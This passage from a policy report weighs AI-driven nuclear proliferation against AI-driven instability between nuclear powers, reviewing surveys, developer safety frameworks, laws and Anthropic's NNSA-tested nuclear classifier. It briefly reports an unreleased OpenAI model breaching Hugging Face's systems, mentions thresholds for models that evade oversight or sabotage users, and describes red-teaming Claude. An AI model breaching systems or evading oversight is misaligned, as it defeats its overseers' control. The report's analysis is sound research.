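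The range of possible death tolls is much wider for a war, because hunger might cause most of the deaths. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, an effect known as nuclear winter. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia could kill 360 million people directly and more than 5 billion through famine. They estimated that a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons could kill 27 million directly and starve about 255 million.

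The famine figures are based on the assumption that countries stop trading food, and they depend on how much soot rises high enough to stay up. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled a similar war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to wash it out. Robock's group replied that the area Reisner's team had modelled contained too little to burn. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, accepts that nuclear winter might kill more people than blast, radiation and fallout if a war hit many cities. But he considers both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war highly uncertain, and he calls it a catastrophic risk but not an existential one.

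A nuclear conflict could also stop early. Specialists who studied possible wars for the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) generally thought an adversary's first nuclear explosion would most likely be a test or demonstration, which might kill nobody.

For the two dangers to have equal expected harm, AI would have to add more to the probability of a single detonation than to the probability of a war. The table shows how many times more.

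| | War kills 10 million | War kills 100 million | War kills 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bomb kills 50,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| One bomb kills 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| One bomb kills 500,000 | 20 | 200 | 10,000 |

### How likely people think nuclear war is

Williams and colleagues ran the largest survey of specialists on this question between March and August 2024. They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. Opinions varied widely within each group, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia or Eastern Europe.

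The survey's report also lists earlier ones, which asked about different outcomes.

| Year of survey | Outcome | Respondents | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts | 29% |
| 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts | 20% |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12 experts | 8% |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 88 superforecasters | 4% |
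| 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 110 experts | 5% |
| 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 41 superforecasters | 1% |

We can't tell from history which of these forecasters are right. The world has gone 81 years without nuclear war since 1945. The chance of that would have been about 44% if the risk had been 1% a year, and still about 8% at 3% a year. The median expert's forecast of 5% by 2045 equals only about 0.24% a year.

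Forecasts about particular crises vary even more. According to the Carnegie Endowment, eight skilled forecasters estimated in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the next month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. In Carnegie's own three workshops, held in 2024, experts estimated step by step how a crisis that had killed 25 people might escalate to a nuclear attack on a US state. Carnegie found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty", which it attributed mainly to disagreement about how escalation works. The London estimates differed by much more than the factor of 1,000 in the break-even example, so knowing the death tolls would not settle the comparison.

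*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader survey by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. In November and December 2025, 22% of its 447 respondents expected a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. This figure is the share of respondents who expected nuclear use, not their estimate of its probability. In the previous year's survey, only 51.6% said that nobody would use one (Malay Mail, 2025). The actual danger is unlikely to have fallen that much in a year.

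### The missing estimate of AI's effect

Participants in the 2024 survey also estimated how various events before 2030 would change their forecasts of a catastrophe by 2045. The table gives the median chance of each event, followed by how many times higher the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened.

| Event before 2030 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A non-state group gets a nuclear weapon | 1%, 2 times | 0.3%, 1.8 times |
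| Iran gets one | 25%, 1.5 times | 30%, 1.2 times |
| Another new state gets one | 1%, 1.3 times | 5%, 1.2 times |
| China invades Taiwan | 25%, 2.3 times | 19%, 1.9 times |
| The US and Russia fight, with over 500 deaths in a year | 5%, 3.1 times | 1.8%, 2.8 times |
| A state launches after wrongly concluding it is under attack | 1.3%, 3 times | 0.1%, 3 times |

Williams and colleagues warn that these changes are not estimates of cause and effect. A war between Russia and the United States would make a catastrophe more likely, but it would also be evidence that relations were already worse than the forecaster had thought. The possibility that submarines become easier to detect, one of the main fears about AI and first strikes, did not change the median forecast.

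Published surveys give probabilities for nuclear war, for a terrorist group getting a bomb and for new nuclear states, but not for how much AI raises or lowers them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) covers the chances of agreeing on confidence-building measures for AI, not AI's effect on those probabilities. Allison and Herzog do estimate AI's contribution to secret weapons programmes, but their numbers follow from growth rates they assumed.

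The 2024 survey comes closest. Participants estimated how much the risk of catastrophe would fall if the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France agreed on how to assess AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and stopped using the kinds they judged high-risk. The median expert estimated a 20% reduction, and the median superforecaster estimated 7%.

These answers allow a very rough comparison. Suppose the 20% cut measures the risk that AI in NC3 would otherwise add. One more nuclear state, other than Iran, raises the experts' estimate of risk by 30%. To do as much harm through the spread of weapons, AI would therefore have to raise the chance of one more nuclear state by about 67 percentage points (20 ÷ 30). The superforecasters' answers give 35 points (7 ÷ 20).

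In the basic version of Allison and Herzog's model, AI adds at most 0.23 undetected weapons programmes per decade. That is too few to make the spread of weapons the greater danger, even if every programme produces a bomb. If AI improves very quickly and states take advantage of it, it adds 1.27 per decade, which is more than enough if most of the programmes succeed. On these numbers, instability is the greater danger unless AI advances so fast that several states try to build a bomb in secret.

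The comparison could be wrong in either direction. An agreement among five rivals might reduce risk partly by improving their relations, so the 20% may overstate what AI adds. It may also understate it, because it leaves out AI in conventional forces and in the other four nuclear-armed states, which may account for much of the danger. The surveys were finished before most of the recent progress in AI, which could have changed the answers on both sides of the comparison.

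### New states and new rivalries

The break-even example treats a new possessor's bomb as a single explosion, but a new nuclear state also changes its relations with the states that already have weapons. A group of n nuclear-armed states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from nine states to ten raises the number of pairs from 36 to 45, an increase of a quarter.

Few of these pairs are hostile. Britain and France are not going to fight a nuclear war with each other, and neither is likely to fight one with India. A tenth nuclear state would add nine pairs, but most of the new risk would come from the one or two whose members are already enemies. If Iran got the bomb, it would form dangerous pairs with Israel and the United States. That might also lead Saudi Arabia to get one, which would make Iran and Saudi Arabia a third dangerous pair.

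Aylward and colleagues found that 85% of respondents expected at least one new nuclear-armed country or territory within ten years. Of those, 66% named Iran, 53% Saudi Arabia, 47% South Korea and about 30% Turkey. Several of these states could acquire weapons partly in response to one another, so if AI helped one of them build an arsenal, others might follow.

If another new nuclear state raises the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 6.5%, as the 2024 survey suggests, the extra 1.5 percentage points amount to at least 150,000 expected deaths, since a catastrophe means more than 10 million. Counting only the new state's own use of a bomb gives a much lower figure. If one new arsenal in fifty led to a detonation that killed 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 2,000 per new arsenal. The break-even example could therefore understate the harm from proliferation many times over. The superforecasters'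 answers imply about 20,000 expected deaths, which is well below 150,000 but still ten times the 2,000 figure. Multiplying medians is crude, and these totals could easily be too high by a factor of two.

Much of today's instability also began as proliferation. When participants divided the risk of catastrophe among rivalries, they gave fairly similar shares to Russia and NATO, China and the United States, India and Pakistan, the Korean Peninsula, and Israel and Iran. India, Pakistan and North Korea all first tested nuclear devices in 1974 or later, and Iran has never tested one.

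### War over a suspected bomb

A weapons programme can lead to war before it produces a weapon. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the United States then bombed three of Iran's main nuclear sites. Aylward and colleagues describe the aim as destroying Iran's nuclear programme. US intelligence had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although it had enough uranium enriched close to weapons grade to make several bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States attacked because they considered it enough that Iran might soon be able to build a bomb. The war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, according to its government.

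The nuclear programme was also one of the stated reasons for the 2026 war, but it explains that war less fully. President Trump named Iran's missiles and navy as targets too, and urged Iranians to take over their government, so it is harder to say whether the war would have happened without the nuclear dispute.

No public evidence shows that AI caused either government to start these wars, but AI could make similar wars more likely without helping anyone build a bomb. Inspectors can reassure a rival only if it believes they would notice a secret programme. If governments came to think that AI could hide one, a clean inspection report would reassure a fearful rival less, and it might attack sooner. An AI tool could also produce false evidence, as happened with the report about the Chinese ship.

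A preventive war fought with conventional weapons adds relatively little to total expected harm on its own. If AI adds a 1 in 100 chance of a war that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths, the same as if it added a one in a million chance of a war that kills 100 million. The larger concern is that an attack could draw in another nuclear power or convince the victim that it needs nuclear weapons.

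In the Atlantic Council's survey before the 2025 attack on Iran, nearly 73% of respondents expected Iran to have nuclear weapons within ten years. In the survey after it, about 56% did (66% of the 85% who expected any new nuclear state). The respondents were not all the same people, but the drop suggests that experts thought the bombing had reduced the chance of an Iranian bomb without coming close to eliminating it.

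### Whether more nuclear states bring caution

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the spread of nuclear weapons could make the world safer. According to *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026), he reasoned that leaders often misjudge the harm a conventional war would do, but anyone can see what a nuclear war would do. Leaders therefore become more cautious once both sides have the bomb. Waltz wrote in 1988 that the "probability of major war among states having nuclear weapons approaches zero". If he is right, the spread of nuclear weapons to a new state might even prevent wars between it and its neighbours.

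There is some recent support for this. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the journalist Bob Woodward reported that US intelligence estimated in autumn 2022 that there was a 50% chance Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, later acknowledged that such fears were part of why the US was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons. But caution also has a drawback, because Russia could invade its neighbour knowing that NATO would hesitate to intervene.

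Scott Sagan, Waltz's best-known critic, replied that military organisations do not always behave like cautious leaders. A new nuclear state may leave its weapons exposed to attack, handle them unsafely or give too much influence to officers who favour striking first. Its neighbours may also attack before its arsenal is ready. Researchers dispute the historical evidence because they disagree on what counts as a near miss. The published counts that Williams and colleagues list range from three cases since 1945 to 24 since 1956.

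Zatsepina adds that Waltz's argument depends on leaders who can see the consequences clearly, and AI could leave them with less time and with advice they cannot check. States also mean different things by deterrence. Russia's version combines military and non-military pressure in both peacetime and war, so a Western AI system built on other assumptions could mistake a Russian warning for preparation to attack. The argument is conceptual. Zatsepina explains how a misunderstanding could arise but does not estimate how often one would, and makes no claim about what AI Russia actually uses.

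Waltz argues that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious. If so, they have that effect on leaders in Washington and Beijing as well as in newly nuclear states. This lowers the estimated risk from both dangers, so the argument helps less in comparing them than it first appears to. It also gives little reassurance about terrorists, who may have no territory or population to lose.

### What exists now and what could be undone

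The dangers also differ in when they would arrive and how long they would last.

| Effect of AI | When it could matter | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in intelligence and conventional targeting | Now | A military can withdraw the software, but not undo an attack |
| Bad advice to leaders in a nuclear crisis | Possible with current models | Easy to stop before staff come to depend on it |
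| Arms build-ups driven by fear of a rival's AI | Possible now | Slow, since arsenals last for decades |
| A reliable first strike against a major power | Only with much better AI, sensors and weapons | Hard, though rivals could respond as it developed |
| Help with a state's secret bomb programme | Partly now, more as models improve | Hard once the state has a weapon |

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, treats AI as already present in military and nuclear command and says that the United States, China and Russia are racing to add more. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026 thought that the risk from AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) varied greatly by use, with research and development less risky and decision support potentially extremely risky. One speaker pointed out that slow human diplomacy can help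 calm a crisis, a benefit that faster systems could remove.

AI could contribute to a crisis between existing nuclear powers this year, but any additional nuclear-armed state that results from it is probably years away. Even if AI soon made secret weapons programmes much harder to detect, a state would still need time to build its plants and produce nuclear material.

A danger that arrives later can still do more harm, because a new arsenal can add risk for decades. Suppose a faulty AI tool adds 0.5 percentage points of war risk a year until a military withdraws it after three years, for a total of about 1.5 points. A new nuclear state that adds only 0.05 points a year for 50 years adds about 2.5. The 2024 survey misses most of this difference because its forecasts stop at 2045. If AI helped a state get the bomb in 2035, they would cover only the first ten years of its arsenal.

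Instability between nuclear-armed states is the harder danger to reverse if an AI tool causes a war before anyone withdraws it. Governments would usually have years to respond to a new weapons programme, provided they detected it.

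## How AI developers and regulators define nuclear risk

When AI developers and regulators write about nuclear risk, they nearly always mean the risk that a model might help someone build, obtain or use a nuclear weapon. None of their main documents sets a threshold for the risk that AI could push nuclear-armed states towards war.

### What developers' frameworks cover

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each one triggers. These frameworks usually cover nuclear weapons under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, though some now give the nuclear part little weight.

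OpenAI used to track nuclear risk closely, so it tested o1 on nuclear questions in 2024. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced in April 2025 that OpenAI had given the risk a lower rank. The policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two ranks. The higher rank, the tracked categories, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each tracked category has thresholds, and OpenAI may not release a model that crosses one until it has adequate safeguards. Nuclear and radiological risk is now in the lower rank, the research categories, which OpenAI studies and tries to develop tests for but which have no such thresholds.

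OpenAI defines the nuclear part of the category as the ability to enable or greatly speed up "the development of or access to a nuclear threat while remaining undetected". This is close to Allison and Herzog's fear that a state could use AI to hide a weapons programme. OpenAI said it made the move because building a working weapon takes a lot of classified information and expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous nuclear requests and tests whether they do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks, but he said he was fine with this change.

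The framework comes closest to nuclear command in its cybersecurity category. The highest threshold there covers a model that can break into well-defended systems without human help, and OpenAI's description of the possible harm includes the hacking of military systems. In August 2026 OpenAI reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased model had recently breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes to how OpenAI monitors, aligns and contains its own models, but the changes don't address what a military might do with those models.

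In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The framework lists CBRN as one of four risk categories and divides it into three tiers. The lowest tier covers minor help of any kind. The upper two mention only biological and chemical threats, so a model could give substantial help with a nuclear weapon without fitting either tier. OpenAI repeats its reasons from 2025 and says it will keep researching the nuclear case with national security officials.

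Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In March 2025 it added a threshold to its Responsible Scaling Policy for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop CBRN weapons, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold was well aimed, because AI could probably do most for the spread of nuclear weapons by helping a state that has some industry but no bomb. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and the weapons thresholds in the version in force since July cover only chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, discusses a biological and chemical threshold. The automated system that Anthropic finished in October to find ways around its safeguards also concentrates on those weapons, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety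 Roadmap Updates*.

Two of Anthropic's other thresholds come closer to covering instability. The first applies to models that could automate research so thoroughly that they threaten international security or rapidly upset the global balance of power. Anthropic lists weapons development as an example. A model that made satellites and interceptors cheap enough for a disarming first strike, as Pimpale fears, would fit this description, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. The second is for AI that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold may eventually apply to AI inside governments. But it concerns models that work against their users, and most of the danger in warning and intelligence comes from ordinary mistakes.

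Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* classes nuclear weapons as a misuse risk, alongside cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its other capability levels cover machine-learning research and models that might evade oversight. Version 3.1, from April 2026, is the latest listed on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page. The company's October 2026 assessment of a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, also treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks as misuse.

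### What the laws cover

Laws on frontier AI use much the same categories, partly because legislators borrowed from the companies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, names four risks that developers must always assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows it closely and defines CBRN risk as the risk of enabling "attacks or accidents". A nuclear launch after a false AI warning might literally count as an accident, but the examples that follow are about lowering barriers for malicious actors and increasing the damage that weapons do. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or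 national security purposes. The Code does ask developers to look for other risks to public security, so a developer could add nuclear escalation to its list, though OpenAI has not done so.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets a low bar for severity. It applies to a single incident that could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

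The false report about the Chinese ship would have met none of these conditions, even if it had started a war. The chatbot gave nobody a weapon, it was under its user's control, and people made every decision that followed. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so it probably would not have covered the episode anyway.

| Document | Date of current version | How it treats nuclear weapons | Nearest it comes to instability |
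|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | April 2025, under revision | Research category, with no threshold | Cyber threshold that mentions military systems |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | May 2026 | Part of CBRN, but absent from the upper tiers | "Accidents" |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | July 2026 | No threshold | Research that upsets the balance of power |
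| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | April 2026 | Part of CBRN, under misuse | Cyber threshold |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Part of CBRN | "Accidents" and other risks to public security |
| California's law | In force since January 2026 | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Conduct without human oversight |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, follows the same pattern. It has a section on biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, but none on nuclear weapons. It discusses automation bias as a threat to human autonomy.

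### Instability and OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it chooses the risks it tracks. It requires each to meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of what a model can do closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
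- **Net new:** the outcome was out of reach with the tools of about 2021, at least for that actor, on that scale or at that cost.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it after the event.

OpenAI has not published an assessment of instability against these criteria. Applying them to both dangers gives a mixed result.

| Criterion | Acquisition | Instability |
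|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, mainly for states with a nuclear industry | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly, because much of the knowledge is classified | Poorly, because the harm depends on how people use the model |
| Severe | Yes | Yes |
| Net new | Yes, if the actor could not have built a bomb without AI | Mostly no |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes, once someone uses the bomb | Yes, once someone launches |

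Instability easily meets the criterion of severity. It also has a plausible path, since the episode with the Chinese ship followed the first few steps of one. Instability may fit the last criterion better than acquisition does, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile, while other governments could have years to respond to a new weapons programme before anyone used a bomb. Slower forms of instability, such as arms build-ups, fit less well.

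The measurability criterion is harder to meet. Tests for biological weapons are based on the assumption that a more capable model is more dangerous. In warning and intelligence, greater capability could raise or lower the danger. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and it adds danger only if people's trust in it grows more than the improvement justifies. A developer can't measure that trust by testing the model without its users. Even the model's recommendations depend heavily on the prompt, as the simulated crises showed. Researchers could measure parts of the problem, such as how often a model invents facts when it summarises intelligence, but no score would track the chance of war closely enough to meet the criterion.

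The requirement that a risk be net new is the hardest one for instability to meet. Nuclear war was already possible in 2021, between the same states and on the same scale, and AI would mostly change how likely it is. If AI doubled the yearly chance of a war that kills 100 million people, from 0.2% to 0.4%, it would add 200,000 expected deaths a year without making any new outcome possible. The criterion sensibly keeps developers from blaming AI for every old danger, but it also excludes large increases in the probability of an old disaster. A disarming strike on a major nuclear power fits the criterion best, since no state could carry one out in 2021, but it is also one of the least likely forms of instability.

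The acquisition of nuclear weapons also has trouble meeting OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk. By saying that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, OpenAI in effect admits that the risk isn't measurable enough to track. OpenAI created the research categories for risks that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria. Instability between nuclear-armed states seems to qualify on the same terms as acquisition.

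In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, partly because it thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. One could make the same argument for leaving out nuclear stability, which depends far more on militaries and diplomats than on any AI company. But OpenAI also said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and nuclear war clearly does.

### A classifier for nuclear conversations

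Although Anthropic's policy now has no nuclear threshold, the company helped build one of the few publicly documented safeguards against nuclear misuse. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, trying to draw dangerous information out of them. NNSA then gave the company a list of indicators for distinguishing conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed sharing.

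Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations roughly as a spam filter sorts email. NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier with example prompts from NNSA and hundreds of artificial ones it generated, some harmful and some harmless. NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

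In 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and had not wrongly flagged any harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since the only errors were missed harmful prompts, these figures reveal the make-up of the test. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then:

0.052 × h = 0.038

This gives h ≈ 0.73, so nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. A set of 300 would then contain about 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and 81 harmless ones. A perfect score on 81 harmless prompts does not rule out some false positives, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 81 right.

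Far less than three-quarters of real traffic is harmful. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a nuclear weapon, and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a million conversations, it would catch nine or ten of the ten real attempts and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so under 1% of its flags would be correct. Most missile warnings are false for the same reason, but a false flag from the classifier has much milder consequences because someone can review the conversation without time pressure.

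Anthropic found false positives once it began running the classifier on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations in which people were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a fairer test than one the classifier's designers had prepared, but Anthropic did not report catching anyone who was really trying to build a bomb.

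The 5% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed are hard to interpret. Someone who needed many answers would risk being caught with each prompt, but someone who found one wording that worked could keep using it. The test prompts also came from NNSA's examples, so the classifier may do worse on approaches that NNSA did not think of.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, questioned both the tests and the classifier in an October 2025 interview with *WIRED*. She argued that if Claude's training had included no sensitive nuclear material, NNSA's failure to get dangerous answers would not show that its questions had been thorough, because the model might have contained no dangerous information. She thought a classifier based on that inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would be a poor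 safeguard. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, is meant to prepare for future risks.

The two positions are compatible. Khlaaf is right that a test's quality is hard to judge when a weak model reveals nothing, and since NNSA has not published what its staff found, outsiders can't tell how much the model knew. Her objection becomes somewhat weaker as models improve, because a model with strong general skills in physics and engineering might work out things that were never in its training data. An inexpensive classifier is then a reasonable precaution against a future danger. But using one doesn't show that the danger is large today, and neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published evidence that it is.

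Even a perfect version would not reduce instability between nuclear-armed states, because it is meant to let through discussions of nuclear policy and current events. A staff officer asking how a rival would respond to a strike would look much like a student of international relations, and an analyst asking about a ship's cargo might not mention nuclear weapons at all.

### Why acquisition became the default

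The most practical reason is that developers control what their models say. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. A model's refusal can stop someone who wants to build a bomb, at least if they have no other model to use. Refusal is a much less natural response to a defence ministry using a model lawfully for the purpose it paid for. There, the danger comes from a customer the developer trusts, and the developer may never see the conversations.

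Developers can also assess the risk of misuse before they decide whether to release a model, which is the decision most framework thresholds govern. They can hire specialists to ask the model dangerous questions and judge the answers. How far a military will rely on the model, how its officers will check the output, and how a rival will react become clear only after release.

CBRN was also an established category. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and governments have since built treaties, export controls and emergency services around much the same group. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI described a dangerous model partly as one that would make it easier for non-experts to design or acquire CBRN weapons. The grouping directs attention to access, a problem common to chemical,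 biological and nuclear weapons. Deterrence, launch on warning and second-strike forces have no close equivalent in biology or chemistry, so a policy that covers all these weapons together tends to leave those subjects out.

Secrecy also led the Frontier Model Forum to exclude weapon design from its 2025 workshops. The workshops were designed to cover only malicious people and civilian nuclear sites, so they left out the command and control of nuclear forces.

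Governments have their own reasons to exempt their armed forces from AI law, as the exemptions in California and the EU show. One can defend this as a division of labour in which companies guard against misuse by the public and militaries test their own systems. That was easier to defend when militaries mostly used software designed for them, but the Pentagon now plans to give its whole staff commercial models.

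## What AI safety would do differently if instability is the greater danger

If instability is the greater danger, AI safety work would have to cover how militaries use models as well as the knowledge the models contain. The main proposals address different stages between a mistake and a war, and AI developers could carry out only some of them.

| Proposal | Step it acts on | Who could carry it out |
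|---|---|---|
| Tests for escalation and false confidence | Intelligence, assessment and advice | Developers and government testers |
| Terms for military customers | The same steps, once a military has the model | Developers, defence ministries, legislators |
| Sharing test methods with nuclear commands | Warning and assessment inside NC3 | Developers and the commands |
| Fail-safe reviews | Every step from warning to launch | Each nuclear-armed government alone |
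| Limits on AI-aided counterforce | Fear of a disarming strike | Rival governments together |
| Incident channels | The response once an error affects a rival | Rival governments together |

### Testing models for military work

A test for escalation would give a model the same crisis many times, with changes in wording that shouldn't matter, and record how often its advice changed. The simulated crises suggest that many models would do badly. Setting a limit on how often a model may recommend escalation is harder. Helping a stranger build a bomb is always wrong, but a threat sometimes prevents a war, so a model that never recommended threats could also give bad advice. A standard for consistency would be easier to agree on, since nobody wants advice that depends on the order in which the options are listed.

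Passing such a test would not prove a model safe. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write that there is still no way to verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre.

A test for false confidence would be closer to what has already gone wrong. Testers could give analysts ship manifests and intercepted messages for which the right answer is known, have them write reports with a model's help, and count the false claims that get through. If e is the share of the model's drafts that contain a serious error and c is the share of those errors that the analyst catches, the share of reports that go up the chain with an error is:

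e × (1 − c)

Suppose an old model makes errors in 4% of drafts and analysts catch 90% of those errors, so 0.4% of the reports that reach commanders contain errors. A new model makes errors in 1% of drafts, but analysts trust it more and catch only half, so 0.5% of reports contain errors. A test of the model alone would show a fourfold improvement, even though commanders would receive slightly more reports with errors.

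Rare errors also take a lot of testing to find. If testers check 300 reports and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. A military that wrote 10,000 such reports a month could still send up to 100 false ones.

Developers could run a first version of this test with volunteers and public documents. A realistic version needs trained analysts and secret data, so a government would have to run it. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the US defence act for fiscal 2026 includes a framework for assessing and overseeing the Pentagon's AI models, and that framework could include such a test. The evidence that the test is needed comes mainly from the false report about the Chinese ship and from experiments on automation bias, most of which did not involve intelligence analysts.

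### Terms for military customers

A developer could write safeguards into its military contracts. The terms might require a label on any intelligence report that AI helped write, a record of the prompts and sources, and a check of the original evidence before anyone uses force. They could also forbid using a general-purpose model to raise or confirm a nuclear alarm.

If the false report about the Chinese ship had carried a label, officials might have asked about the report's origin before planes took off. But if most reports carried the same label, people would soon stop noticing it.

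A single company has limited power to set terms for how a military uses its models. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. Requiring labels and records would restrict a military less than banning a whole kind of use, so it may be easier to get a military to agree to them.

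Legislators could impose similar terms on every supplier at once. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would make a named commander accountable for each attack, however much AI had contributed to choosing the target. Systems would have to keep records detailed enough for a later review and give operators timely information about the quality of the data. Senior officials would have to approve each system before development and again before use. However, the bill applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. A chatbot that helps an analyst write about a ship's cargo is probably neither, so the bill would not cover the best-documented case of this kind.

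### Working with nuclear commands

In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission because they help it analyse large amounts of data. The quotation appears in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association. The commander did not say which systems he meant, and his command also does planning and intelligence work far from any launch decision. Even so, his staff now need to know how such software fails.

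The Nuclear Threat Initiative says the people who build frontier models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. Sharing test methods could narrow this gap without revealing many secrets. Anthropic's nuclear classifier is a partial precedent. In this case, an AI developer would give its tests to the nuclear command, which would run them on secret data and report only the general kinds of failure it found.

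Little data exists for testing how well AI would recognise a nuclear attack, because no country with a modern warning system has ever suffered one. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research institute RSIS, warns that a system which does well in simulations may struggle in real operations. But warning centres have decades of experience with harmless launches and faulty sensors, so they could test fairly well whether AI dismisses false alarms. This favours using AI only to cast doubt on alarms. However, good results might lead a command to adopt AI sooner and to use it for tasks the tests didn't cover.

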